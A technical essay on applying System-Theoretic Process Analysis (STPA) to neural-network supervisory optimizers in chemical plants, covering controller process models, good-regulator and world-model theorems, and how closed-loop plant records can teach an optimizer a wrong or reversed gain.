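# Wrong and outdated process models inside learned plant optimizers, as a cause of unsafe control in STPA

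## Controller beliefs in STPA and what a learned supervisory optimizer does

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use, ideally before building a system, to work out how it could injure people, wreck equipment or pollute its surroundings. It treats accidents as failures of control. Broken parts can contribute, but losses can also result from interactions between components that all work as designed. In many of the scenarios an STPA identifies, a controller gives a harmful command because its internal model of the equipment, called the *process model*, is wrong.

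A *learned supervisory optimizer* is a neural network that makes some of the operating decisions for a chemical plant, refinery or large cooling system, after training on records of that plant's past operation. It writes *setpoints*, the target values for the ordinary control loops below it. Like other controllers, it acts on some representation of the plant, which can be wrong or out of date. To explain and record such errors, an analyst needs STPA's account of a controller and some idea of where the network sits in the plant.

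### The loop and the four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) builds the whole method from one feedback loop. A controller sends commands to a process through actuators, such as valves and motors, and receives feedback through sensors. The controller contains the process model and the *control algorithm*, the rule that picks a command based on the process model. A thermostat's process model may hold little more than the current room temperature, and its algorithm turns the heat on when that value drops below the desired range.

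Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model "beliefs", a term that does not imply the controller has a mind. A human controller's process model is a mental model. Leveson explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that in software it may be a few variables that the algorithm consults. In *STPA Introduction* (2024), Thomas borrows four conditions for controlling anything from the cybernetician Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to determine its state, and a model of it. Thomas adds that the model has to cover both the system's state and how that state can change.

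A controller has two kinds of belief about its process. Its *state belief* is about the process's present condition, and its *dynamics belief* is about how the process will respond to a command. A thermostat with a bad sensor has a false state belief. If a thermostat set up for a small radiator is connected to a furnace instead, it may have the temperature exactly right and still overheat the room because its dynamics belief is false. The dynamics belief matters most when a controller acts before it gets feedback. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a driver who presses the accelerator at the foot of a hill, before the car has begun to slow. Until the speedometer responds, the driver can rely only on a belief about how the hill and the engine will affect the car's speed.

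An STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will produce a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough. For example, a release of toxic gas is a hazard because it will produce a loss if the wind is blowing toward a town. In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure as a hierarchy of control loops, with authority running from top to bottom. The diagram shows who can command what and who receives feedback, which may differ from the physical wiring, and it does not imply that commands are obeyed.

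In the third step the analysts take each command in the drawing and look for *unsafe control actions*. Leveson and Thomas recognise four types:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
3. The command comes too early, too late or out of order.
4. A continuing command stops too soon or lasts too long.

A command with a numerical value, such as a setpoint, can also be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. These cases belong to the second type. In the fourth step, analysts identify *loss scenarios*, which describe the causal factors that could lead to an unsafe control action or prevent the equipment from carrying out a safe command.

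STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. An analyst may not remove an unsafe control action from the list just because an interlock or a backup would catch it. The safeguard may prove inadequate, and in any case, Leveson and Thomas argue, nobody would design the controller to issue the command on purpose. This rule separates what the controller might do from how the plant would contain the consequences, though it can seem pedantic in a plant with many trips and relief valves.

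STPA is common in aviation, defence and the car industry. Leveson reports that it is used less in process plants, where teams generally rely on HAZOP, a hazard and operability study that examines possible deviations in quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature.

### A false belief with no broken part

The standard illustration is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on arrival at Mars in December 1999. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the software had to shut down the descent engines. According to *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, ground tests showed that the sensors could give false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded, which happened while the lander was still on its parachute. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings,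 as most of the false signals in the tests did, and stored it in memory. When the touchdown logic became active 40 metres above the ground, it would have read the stored signal and shut down the engines immediately. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

Thomas describes this as a single loop. The feedback indicated touchdown in mid-air, so the process model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground. The computer's control algorithm then did what it should do on the ground and disabled the thrusters, which was an unsafe control action because the spacecraft was still in the air.

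The lander sent no data during descent, so the cause is probable and not certain, though JPL's review board had "little doubt" about it. Thomas's statement that every component performed exactly as designed is a little too simple. Designers had meant the software to disregard touchdown signals that came before the logic became active, and the board found that programmers had not implemented this properly. Leveson and Thomas trace the fault to an earlier stage, the software requirements, which never mentioned the false signals. No part broke in either account, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. A more conventional analysis did come close to finding the problem. Before the landing, a JPL team working with a fault tree listed premature touchdown detection as a possible failure, but it dropped its concern after the contractor described the software's design and testing.

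Thomas's wording of the unsafe control action follows a rule that analysts often break. The context must be the true state of the process, never the controller's belief about it. "The computer disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air" is correct, but "The computer disables the thrusters when it wrongly believes the spacecraft has landed" is not, because it includes a cause of the unsafe action in its description. Leveson and Thomas make the same point with an aircraft's automatic brakes, where the unsafe control action is braking during a normal takeoff, whatever the brake controller believed at the time.

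The rule lets engineers list a learned optimizer's unsafe setpoints without knowing how its network works, because the list depends on the plant and its hazards. The list stays valid when they replace the network. Engineers consider the optimizer's beliefs only at the fourth step of STPA.

### How a process model comes to differ from reality

At that fourth step an analyst may not stop at the words "flawed process model", since nobody can design a safeguard against a flaw without knowing where it came from. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for the mismatch:

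1. The controller receives incorrect feedback, as Mars Polar Lander's computer did.
2. The controller receives correct feedback and misinterprets or ignores it. During anti-skid braking a wheel's measured speed can touch zero for a moment, and a brake controller may register that the aircraft has stopped.
3. The feedback arrives late or never. On a flooded runway the wheels may skim over the water without spinning up, so that no touchdown indication reaches the brakes.
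4. The necessary feedback does not exist. A flight computer may record that a control surface has moved simply because it sent the order, in a design with no sensor to report otherwise.

All four concern information that reaches, or fails to reach, a controller in service. They suit state beliefs well but dynamics beliefs less well, because a controller can go into service with a false dynamics belief already built in. Leveson's 2026 paper covers this case, listing a model "flawed from the beginning" alongside incorrect, missing and delayed feedback. Its examples are poor training for people and software flaws for automation. A network that has learned something false from plant records arguably belongs under both.

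The second reason also applies more widely than its examples suggest. One explanation Leveson and Thomas list for ignored feedback is that the controller has no process model with the necessary conditions to update. If the plant begins to respond differently, a network whose weights are fixed after installation may receive accurate readings of the change every minute, but it will not revise what it learned about how the plant responds.

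### Tuning constants as beliefs

The Handbook's text on process models tells analysts to consider beliefs about "dynamic behavior", and a footnote to that phrase is important to any application of STPA to neural networks. The footnote concerns the PID controller, the usual feedback controller in industry. A PID controller adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated over time (the integral) and the error's rate of change (the derivative). An engineer tunes it by choosing a constant for each term. Leveson and Thomas hold that these constants represent beliefs about the dynamics of the process, and that false beliefs can make the loop unstable and its commands unsafe.

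It may seem odd to call a number in a formula a belief. A stripped-down case shows why it is reasonable. Suppose a controller with only the integral term adjusts a steam valve once a minute to hold a temperature. Each minute it takes the error *e*, the target minus the measurement, and moves the valve by *c* × *e* per cent. Let *K* be the process's *gain*, here the number of degrees by which one per cent more valve opening raises the temperature, and suppose the effect is complete within the minute. The next error is then

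*e*(next) = (1 − *K* × *c*) × *e*

The ideal constant is *c* = 1/*K*, which removes the error in one move. The engineer does not know *K* exactly and instead sets *c* = 1/*K*(est), where *K*(est) is an estimate. Each minute the error is multiplied by 1 − *K*/*K*(est), which is zero if the estimate is correct. If the true gain is half the estimate, half the error remains after each move and the loop is sluggish. If the true gain is two and a half times the estimate, the factor is −1.5, and an error of 4 degrees becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, even though every temperature reading is correct.

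This controller has no variable named "gain", but its constant *c* is a sensible choice only if the gain is near 1/*c*, so anyone who knows the formula can infer the controller's belief about the gain from *c*. In a trained network, a training procedure rather than an engineer chooses the constants, called *weights*, which number in the thousands or millions. By the footnote's reasoning, the weights also embody assumptions about how the plant responds, but these are much harder to infer.

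The tuning constants are part of the rule that picks commands, so an analyst could just as well classify a bad constant as a flaw in the control algorithm. The Handbook allows this. Its footnote says that tuning problems "can be captured here", not that they must be, and its list of algorithm flaws includes algorithms that become inadequate as things change. The mathematics doesn't settle the choice. The reason to classify the constant under the process model is that the analyst must then write down what the controller assumes about the plant, in terms that someone can check against the plant, and ask what feedback could have exposed the error, whereas recording that "the algorithm was inadequate" prompts neither step.

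### Where the optimizer sits in a plant

A process plant has several layers of automatic control. The lowest layer consists of sensors, valves, pumps and heaters. Above it, a *distributed control system* (DCS), a network of industrial computers, runs hundreds or thousands of simple control loops, most of them PID. Each loop compares a measurement with its setpoint and adjusts a valve or a motor, commonly every second or faster. The supervisory layer above the DCS coordinates many loops at once and works more slowly, usually on a scale of minutes. For decades, engineers have used controllers with an explicit mathematical model of the plant in this layer, and a learned supervisory optimizer works in the same position.

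The optimizer reads what the DCS collects: temperatures, pressures, flows, levels, valve positions, current setpoints, and whether each loop is in automatic or manual. It may also read laboratory results, which can be hours old, along with weather, prices and production targets. It writes setpoints but does not normally move valves itself. Engineers usually program the DCS to reject setpoints outside fixed limits and to restrict how fast setpoints change. Operators in the control room can switch the optimizer off and enter values by hand.

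A separate *safety instrumented system* operates outside this chain, with its own sensors, logic and often shut-off valves. It stops equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit, and the optimizer has no authority over it. Under STPA's worst-case rule, a setpoint still counts as unsafe even if this system or the DCS limits could prevent the harm. The safety system also cannot be relied on to catch every unsafe setpoint, because it can respond only to conditions that its designers foresaw and fitted sensors for.

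In the control structure, the optimizer controls the DCS, which in turn controls the equipment. The optimizer's belief about dynamics therefore has to cover both the equipment and its control loops. Retuning a loop changes how the plant responds to a setpoint, even if the equipment stays the same. If a loop is in manual, or its valve is already wide open, the optimizer can raise the setpoint without any effect. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a common flaw for an algorithm to assume that its earlier commands took effect.

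The four types of unsafe control action carry over directly to a learned optimizer. For example, an optimizer that sets the feed rate of a cooled reactor could raise the feed setpoint when the cooling circuit has no capacity left. It could also leave the setpoint unchanged when cooling is failing and the feed should be reduced. STPA counts this omission as an unsafe control action too.

Operators are also controllers with their own process models, which must cover both the plant and the automation they supervise. Leveson regards this supervision as harder than the direct control it replaced, and expects AI in process control to make it harder still.

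### The terms from machine learning

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well on some measure. Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, where the measure is a *reward*, a number assigned to each period of operation. The reward might be the energy saved minus a penalty for straying outside limits.

A *policy* is a function that maps the current readings to a command. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given state, or from a given command in that state; a controller can use it to pick the candidate command with the highest estimate. A *dynamics model* predicts the next readings from the current ones and a candidate command. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar where the data were plentiful and to differ where they were sparse,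 so engineers use the difference, called the *ensemble spread*, to measure uncertainty. *Offline training* means learning only from stored records, without trying commands on the plant.

In some designs, the policy corresponds to STPA's control algorithm and the dynamics model to its process model. Other designs have only a policy, with no separate part that makes predictions.

Which beliefs an optimizer can correct in service also depends on its design. Fresh readings update its state belief every cycle, but the weights of an offline-trained network usually stay fixed until someone outside the control loop retrains it. Leveson and Thomas warn about similar outside interventions in aircraft, where a manufacturer may update software and the models it uses over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. A retrained optimizer can likewise return to service with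 a different dynamics belief but the same interface and name, and the operators' understanding of it will then be out of date.

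## Whether a trained optimizer holds a model of the plant, and where

STPA takes from Ashby the condition that a controller needs a model of whatever it controls. If that condition is mathematically necessary, every optimizer that works has a process model, and the analyst only has to find it. Otherwise, an optimizer might run a plant well without one, and a loss scenario based on a "flawed process model" would explain very little. Theorists have been trying to prove that the condition is necessary since 1970, with partial success.

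### The good regulator theorem and its repairs

Conant and Ashby made an early attempt in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together produce an outcome. In a plant, the event might be the grade of the incoming feed, the response a temperature setpoint, and the outcome the quality of the product. They define regulation as successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of scatter that is zero if the outcome is always the same.

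In the proof, a regulator responds to feed grade A sometimes with one setpoint and sometimes with another. If the two setpoints lead to different products, the regulator is not optimal, because it could reduce the scatter by favouring whichever product is already more common. If they lead to the same product, the regulator can drop one of them without changing the product. An optimal regulator simplified in this way assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system, and conclude that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must make such a model.

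This sense of "model" is so weak that a card taped to the control panel reading "grade A: 60 degrees, grade B: 70 degrees" satisfies it, though the card doesn't show what would happen at 65 degrees. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that a regulator that copies its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state. Low scatter also doesn't make a controller safe, since one that holds a reactor at the same dangerous temperature every day has an entropy of zero.

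Conant and Ashby's side remark that a changing system needs a changing model still holds. If the system's statistics drift, the best mapping drifts with them, so even the card needs replacing from time to time.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. He first lets the regulator see only measurements. An optimal regulator without needless variation then behaves as if it had worked out the *posterior*, the probability of each system state given the measurements, and had chosen its response from that alone, though it may not do this internally. In the second step, the regulator sees one batch of information and keeps a summary of it. It then sees a second batch, which determines the decision problem it faces, and acts. Wentworth assumes that the regulator decides optimally, that its summary is as small as possible, and that the problems are varied enough for any two different posteriors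 to require different behaviour in at least one of them. Under these assumptions the summary must contain exactly the posterior, in some encoding, because a summary with less information would lead to a wrong decision on some problem and one with more would be larger than necessary.

Training a network is much like this. The plant history is the first batch, the weights are the summary, and the live readings are the second batch. If the "system state" includes the plant's unknown gains, the weights would have to encode a belief about the plant's dynamics. But the match is only approximate, because ordinary training does not find the smallest possible summary and seldom reaches the optimum, and an optimizer with one reward faces a narrow range of problems. The repaired theorem is therefore a reason to expect a model in the weights, but it does not guarantee one.

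Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead treat the model as partly an observer's interpretation. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that update consistently as readings arrive. The interpretation has two parts. A set of conditions that the plant might be in now corresponds to this report's state belief, and a rule for how the plant moves between conditions and what the sensors then show corresponds to its dynamics belief. After each command and reading, the set must include every condition that the rule still allows.

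The update rule need not match the real plant, so this formalism can describe a stale model, in which the state beliefs update correctly under a rule that describes the plant as it was last year. Eventually a reading may arrive that the rule excludes. The set of allowed conditions is then empty, and the mathematics places no constraint on the beliefs that follow.

The theorem is so general that it also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop succeeds in holding a door open, so an observer can credit it with beliefs, which never change. Virgo and colleagues accept this and conclude that some models are trivial. An analyst is therefore justified in attributing beliefs to an optimizer, but still has to show that those beliefs explain something.

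### Theorems about capable agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind replace the simple notion of regulation with demanding tests of competence for an *agent*, the field's term for anything that selects actions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, argue that an agent that copes with changes in its environment must have learned a *causal model*. Such a model specifies which variables influence which, so it can predict the effect of changing a variable as well as which values usually occur together. Their agent makes a single decision from partial observations, and they measure its *regret* δ, the expected loss compared with the best possible decision. They alter the environment by fixing a variable, shifting it, or choosing among such changes at random.

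In almost all environments, if the agent has zero regret after every alteration of this kind, its decisions determine the full causal model of everything that influences its success. The proof mixes two alterations in varying proportions until the best decision changes, and the proportion at which it changes gives a probability. If the regret is at most δ, the decisions determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

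The theorem assumes that the agent knows which alteration has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that adapts without being told would pass the same test. The theorem does not cover plant optimizers, because it also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment that determines success. That assumption is reasonable for classifying images but false for a controller, which exists to affect the plant. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents that do change their environment, and they give a robot in an industrial plant as an example.

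Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and with transition probabilities that never change. The agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance, so δ is here a failure rate. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then compute an estimate *P*(est) with

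|*P*(est) − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

The method gives the agent a series of forced choices between two goals. Suppose the questioner wants to know how often an increase in feed at high load sets off a temperature alarm. The agent can either press button A and then get at most *k* alarms in the next 100 such increases, or press button B and then get more than *k*. A capable agent presses the button for the likelier goal. The questioner repeats this with different values of *k*, and if the agent switches at around 12, the probability is about 12 per cent.

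The theorem's bound is useful only if the agent is competent enough. With *n* = 201 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, a true probability of 10 per cent can be estimated to within about 3 percentage points. With *n* = 3, the error could be over 30 points. The relative error is largest for rare events. For a true probability of 0.1 per cent, even *n* = 201 allows an error of 0.33 points, more than three times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while its model leaves out the unlikely transitions that hazard analysts care about most.

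Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities, since it may be optimal whatever they are. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method did better than the theory guarantees. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound uninformative, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√*n*. The agents had learned from records of random actions, which few plant managers would allow.

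### Why a plant optimizer may fall outside them

An optimizer usually has one reward, and this is the largest gap. The valve controller with a single tuning constant shows why. Suppose its designers also want to spare the valve, so that each minute it chooses the movement *u* that minimises

(*e* − *K* × *u*)² + *λ* × *u*²

where *e* is the present error, *K* the gain that the design assumes and *λ* a penalty on movement. The best choice is

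*u* = *K* × *e* / (*K*² + *λ*)

An analyst examines the finished controller and finds that it always moves the valve by 0.4 × *e*. If *λ* is 1, this is the best rule both for an assumed gain of 0.5 and for an assumed gain of 2, which is four times as large. With the low gain, moving the valve corrects too little of the error to justify a larger movement, and with the high gain a small movement is enough.

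A second goal would separate them. With no penalty on movement, a controller designed for a gain of 0.5 would move the valve by 2 × *e*, and one designed for a gain of 2 would move it by 0.5 × *e*. The forced bets use the same principle on a larger scale. An analyst cannot run this test on a network that has learned only one reward. But some optimizers take targets, limits or energy prices as inputs, and an analyst can vary these offline and compare the responses. This works only within the range of values that the training covered.

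Partial measurement is a subtler problem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see their environment imperfectly or act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets can have a failure rate of one half and reveal nothing. The goals in the extension still refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals refer to observations instead, Cifuentes notes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

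Plant rewards are of this kind because engineers compute them from meter readings. A network can earn full reward for holding the measured outlet temperature without modeling a hot spot between the sensors. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, and most plant rewards accrue minute by minute.

The theorem about goals assumes that the plant does not change, and it recovers the true dynamics because the agent is competent. An optimizer with a stale model is no longer competent in the current plant, so the guarantee fails when an analyst would want it. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that would recover an agent's own model, even if that model is false. However, the variant requires the agent to act consistently with that model across all the goals, which amounts to assuming that the model exists.

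An optimizer that is competent across many goals can also fail when the plant changes. Suppose two temperatures rise together within a single time step. A network can predict both, and pursue any goal that involves them, without representing which one drives the other. If a new bypass line then breaks the link, predicting the temperatures requires that information. Richens and colleagues use an argument of this form to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

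An analyst can still use the contrapositive of the theorem about changing environments. If an optimizer's behaviour reflects no good causal model of the plant, the optimizer must handle some change badly. This justifies a search for loss scenarios but doesn't identify which change to look for.

### Three designs and where each keeps its beliefs

Since the theorems leave the matter open, the analyst has to look at how the engineers built the particular optimizer.

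In a searched predictor, a program proposes many candidate setpoints at each step, a network predicts the consequences of each, and the program sends the one with the best score. BCOOLER, a learned controller for commercial cooling systems, works this way. This design fits STPA's diagram almost exactly. The network's weights hold the model of the plant's dynamics, and the search and its limits, written in ordinary code, are the control algorithm.

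If the network predicts future readings, an analyst can hold the present readings fixed, vary one setpoint and plot the predicted response. If the plot shows that one more tonne of feed per hour raises a reactor's temperature by 0.8 degrees, but a careful test on the plant gives 2 degrees, the predicted gain is too small by a factor of 2.5. The analyst can include this error in a loss scenario. But the plot covers only the conditions the analyst tried, and a network that predicts the response correctly at half load may predict a change in the wrong direction at full load.

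Some optimizers search using a predictor that estimates only a value, the total future reward. A plot of that value can show that more feed improves the score, but not whether the network has underestimated the heat or the designers have set the penalty for heat too low. The value mixes predictions about the plant with preferences about results, even though the design looks modular. However good the predictions are, only a test run shows how the search uses them, for instance when every candidate breaks a limit.

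To build a **simulator-trained policy**, engineers first fit a dynamics model to the plant history and use it as a *learned simulator*. They train the policy on simulated operation, then install it without the simulator. DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power stations, roughly follows this method.

When a policy is trained in a simulator, assumptions about the plant's dynamics exist in both the simulator and the policy. Analysts can plot them in the simulator, just as they can in a predictor that an optimizer searches. In the policy, they remain only as a tendency to issue commands that scored well in the simulator. The two can differ because training may stop early or the policy may be too simple to follow the simulator's finer detail. A plot from the simulator is therefore evidence of what the training rewarded, and the analyst must test the policy itself to learn what it does. One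 useful test is to change a gain in the simulator and see how much change the policy tolerates before it breaks a limit.

With this design, correcting a wrong gain in the simulator does not change the policy running on the plant until engineers retrain and reinstall it. An analyst who inspects the corrected simulator before then could wrongly record that the process model is sound.

Engineers can also train a direct policy, a network that maps readings straight to setpoints, either by copying what operators did or by offline reinforcement learning on the same records. The installed network makes no predictions. An analyst can measure how far each setpoint moves when a reading moves, but as the valve example shows, these slopes do not determine a gain. To learn anything else, the analyst has to test the network's behaviour, for example by giving it readings from a plant whose cooling valve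 is wide open and checking whether it still raises the feed.

A policy trained to copy operators may never have learned the beliefs behind their actions. For example, operators may have cut the feed on hot afternoons because they knew the cooling water was warm, while the network may have learned only to cut the feed when the air is hot. If the plant later gets a chiller, the operators' reason no longer applies, but no part of the network represents that reason.

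Real systems may not fit neatly into one of these categories. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes models that generate future observations and actions jointly, with no separate policy. An analyst could plot such a network's predicted readings, but would still have to check that its commands agree with them.

State belief is usually the easier half to examine, because it comes in through the inputs. If a network receives only the latest readings, the analyst can list them and check what is missing. If it also receives the past hour's readings, it may infer conditions that no sensor measures, such as a fouled heat exchanger from a temperature that responds slowly. Researchers test for this by *probing*, which means fitting a simple second model to predict plant conditions from the network's internal activity.

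The same physical fact can belong to either kind of belief. If fouling hardly varied during training, its effect is fixed in the weights as part of the gain, and later fouling makes the model out of date. If fouling varied widely and showed in the inputs, the network can treat it as part of the plant's present state and update it during operation. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this idea to a planner that keeps a joint belief over the plant's state and over which version of the dynamics now applies. For each thing that can drift, an analyst should ask whether the network has any input that would reveal the drift, and whether the training records contained enough of it to learn from.

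### Whether process model and control algorithm come apart

In a direct policy, STPA's control algorithm and process model share one set of weights. One can reasonably argue that the distinction between them no longer applies, because the plant responds only to commands. If the plant's true gain drifts to 5, the rule "move the valve by 0.4 × *e*" turns each error into an equal error of the opposite sign, and the loop oscillates indefinitely. This happens whether the analyst interprets the rule as assuming a gain of 0.5 or of 2. Virgo and colleagues would add that the choice between interpretations depends partly on the observer. Richens and colleagues make the related point that older results in decision theory can fit beliefs and preferences even to a policy that acts at random.

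One of the other side's two replies is that networks have internal structure that outward behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers have located representations of the environment's state in some policy networks, altered them, and watched the actions change as if the state itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this as proof of a world model could be circular, because an experimenter who requires consistent responses to such alterations has nearly assumed the model already. These experiments also mostly concern state, whereas an analyst worried about an outdated model needs to know about dynamics.

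For STPA, it is more useful to separate false beliefs about the plant from bad priorities by origin than by location. False beliefs come mainly from the records, and bad priorities come from the reward. Engineers can retrain the network on corrected records with the same reward, or on the same records with a different reward, and see which change removes the unsafe setpoint. This is expensive, and the result may vary from one training run to the next. It also fails for a policy that copies operators, because the operators' records reflect both their beliefs and their priorities. Where it works, it shows where the flaw came from, which is what engineers need to find in the fourth step of STPA.

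If neither reply helps, the analyst has no process model to connect an unsafe control action to the feedback or records behind it. With a direct policy, an explanation such as "it assumed spare cooling capacity" may remain a guess, and so may the choice between a new sensor, better records and a heavier penalty as the remedy. The analyst can still file the scenario under the control algorithm and write a requirement on the output, for example that the optimizer must not raise the feed while the cooling valve is more than 95 per cent open. Engineers can enforce this requirement in the DCS without knowing how the network represents the plant, but it protects only against situations that somebody anticipated.

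A direct policy is also harder to monitor, because it gives engineers no predictions to check. When an optimizer predicts temperatures, engineers can compare each prediction with the measured temperature, and a growing gap may reveal a stale model before it causes an unsafe command. Running a separate predictor beside a direct policy may reveal that the plant has changed, but engineers will still have to test the policy to find out whether its commands suit the changed plant.

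## How plant history teaches a wrong model, and how plant changes make a right one stale

Most learned optimizers get their process model from the plant's *historian*, the database that stores years of readings and setpoints. These records are plentiful and easy to get, but they are *closed-loop data*, recorded while operators and control loops were continually correcting the plant. Because the commands respond to the plant's behavior as well as affect it, a network that fits the records closely can still learn a gain that is far too small or has the wrong sign.

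### Why quiet records can reverse a gain

Hartman, Piche and Gerules (2006) give a simple example in *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, a patent assigned to Pavilion Technologies. Base flows into a stirred tank at a constant rate, and a controller adds acid to hold the pH steady. Acid lowers pH, but whenever something else raises the pH, the controller adds more acid, so the records show high pH together with high acid flow. A network trained on these records will learn that acid raises pH.

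A small model shows how strong the effect can be. Let *y* be a temperature's deviation from its usual value, and *u* the deviation of a setpoint that affects it:

*y* = *g* × *u* + *d*

*u* = *r* − *k* × *y*

Here *g* is the true gain and *d* stands for disturbances, such as changes in the feed. Operators lower the setpoint by *k* for each degree that the temperature is too high. The remaining part of the setpoint, *r*, covers moves they make for unrelated reasons, such as a new production target or a deliberate test. Suppose *r* and *d* are independent. Solving the two equations gives

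*u* = (*r* − *k* × *d*) / (1 + *g* × *k*)

*y* = (*g* × *r* + *d*) / (1 + *g* × *k*)

A disturbance that pushes the temperature up therefore pushes the setpoint down. An analyst who fits a straight line to *y* against *u* gets a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of *u*:

*g*(est) = (*g* × var(*r*) − *k* × var(*d*)) / (var(*r*) + *k*² × var(*d*))

Suppose the true gain is 2, *k* = 1 and var(*d*) = 1. If the operators often move the setpoint for their own reasons, so that var(*r*) = 10, the estimated gain is about 1.73, which is tolerable. At var(*r*) = 0.5, the estimate is zero. If the operators rarely make such moves, so that var(*r*) = 0.1, the estimate is about −0.73, and the fitted model predicts that raising the setpoint lowers the temperature.

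The estimate is a weighted average of the true gain *g* and the number −1/*k*, which describes the operators, not the plant. The smaller the deliberate moves are relative to the noise, the more weight −1/*k* gets. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives a general version, in which the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller as noise grows relative to the deliberate moves. Tight control can also make the setpoint appear to do almost nothing. With *k* = 10 and var(*r*) = 0.1, for example, the estimate is about −0.1.

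More data of the same kind will not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. The usual check on a network, testing it on records held back from training, favors the wrong model. In the quiet plant, predictions that use the wrong gain of −0.73 have a typical error of 0.3, while predictions that use the true gain of 2 have a typical error of 1. The wrong model predicts better because the operators' setpoint carries information about the disturbance, so if they have lowered it, the temperature is probably high. Once an optimizer writes the setpoints instead, they no longer carry the same information, and the predictions fail.

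An optimizer that searches a predictor with this fault would respond to a high temperature by raising the setpoint, which heats the plant further. A policy trained in a simulator with the same fault would learn to do the same. A policy that copies the operators learns their rule instead, so it doesn't need to know the plant's gain. That rule is easiest to learn from the quiet records, which are the worst for learning how the plant behaves.

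Besides feedback, Hartman and colleagues mention inputs that move together as a cause of wrong gains. Suppose a temperature rises by 2 degrees per unit of feed and falls by 1 degree per unit of cooling, and operators have always raised both by the same amount. The records show a net rise of 1 degree for each unit of both, which would also happen if feed added 1 degree and cooling did nothing. A network trained on these records could predict every recorded hour correctly and still mispredict the temperature the first time an optimizer moves the feed alone.

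### When delays and test moves help

A time delay can remove the correlation between command and disturbance. If the temperature responds to a setpoint an hour later, and no disturbance lasts that long, the operators chose the setpoint before the current disturbance began. The setpoint and the disturbance are then uncorrelated, and an ordinary fit estimates the gain correctly. But many plant disturbances last much longer than the delay. A poor batch of feed may affect the temperature for a week, and the operators will be correcting for it throughout, so the correlation remains.

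The modeller can also describe the disturbances explicitly. Teaching material from Linköping University gives a formula in which the bias is small wherever the noise model is accurate. *Feedback in Data* (2005), a page from a system identification guide, says that a model with a crude description of the noise can still represent the plant correctly when fitted to open-loop data, but not when fitted to closed-loop data. A network trained only to minimise its squared error has no noise model. The same guide suggests checking whether a fitted model shows an output responding at the instant of the command, because that apparent response may come from the feedback.

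Even when routine data are enough in principle, they may give poor estimates. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, note that routine records are enough only if the delay is long or the sampling is fast. They simulated a heated tank whose true time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds, was 200 seconds. They ran each case 100 times, for 5,000 seconds per run. When the setpoint never moved, the estimates of the time constant had a standard deviation of 90 seconds, even after they discarded estimates above 400 seconds. A single step in the setpoint halfway through the run cut the standard deviation to about 5.5 seconds.

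In *Effect of the Number of Samples on Parameter Bias*, Durand Solis (2025) found that three simulated plants with delays needed at least 2,000 routine samples for roughly unbiased parameter estimates. With smaller datasets, the standard confidence intervals often understated the uncertainty. Other plants may need more or fewer samples. For scale, collecting 2,000 values takes just over two hours for a temperature sampled every four seconds, but almost two years for a laboratory result that arrives every eight hours.

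The most reliable remedy is to make deliberate test moves and record which moves were deliberate. In the small model, each unit of test move *r* raises the setpoint by 1/(1 + *g* × *k*) and the temperature by *g*/(1 + *g* × *k*). Dividing the temperature's response by the setpoint's gives *g* exactly, whatever the operators were doing. The test moves can be small. At var(*r*) = 0.1, where the ordinary fit gave a gain of −0.73, this method would estimate the true gain of 2 with a typical error of about 0.3 from a thousand independent records.

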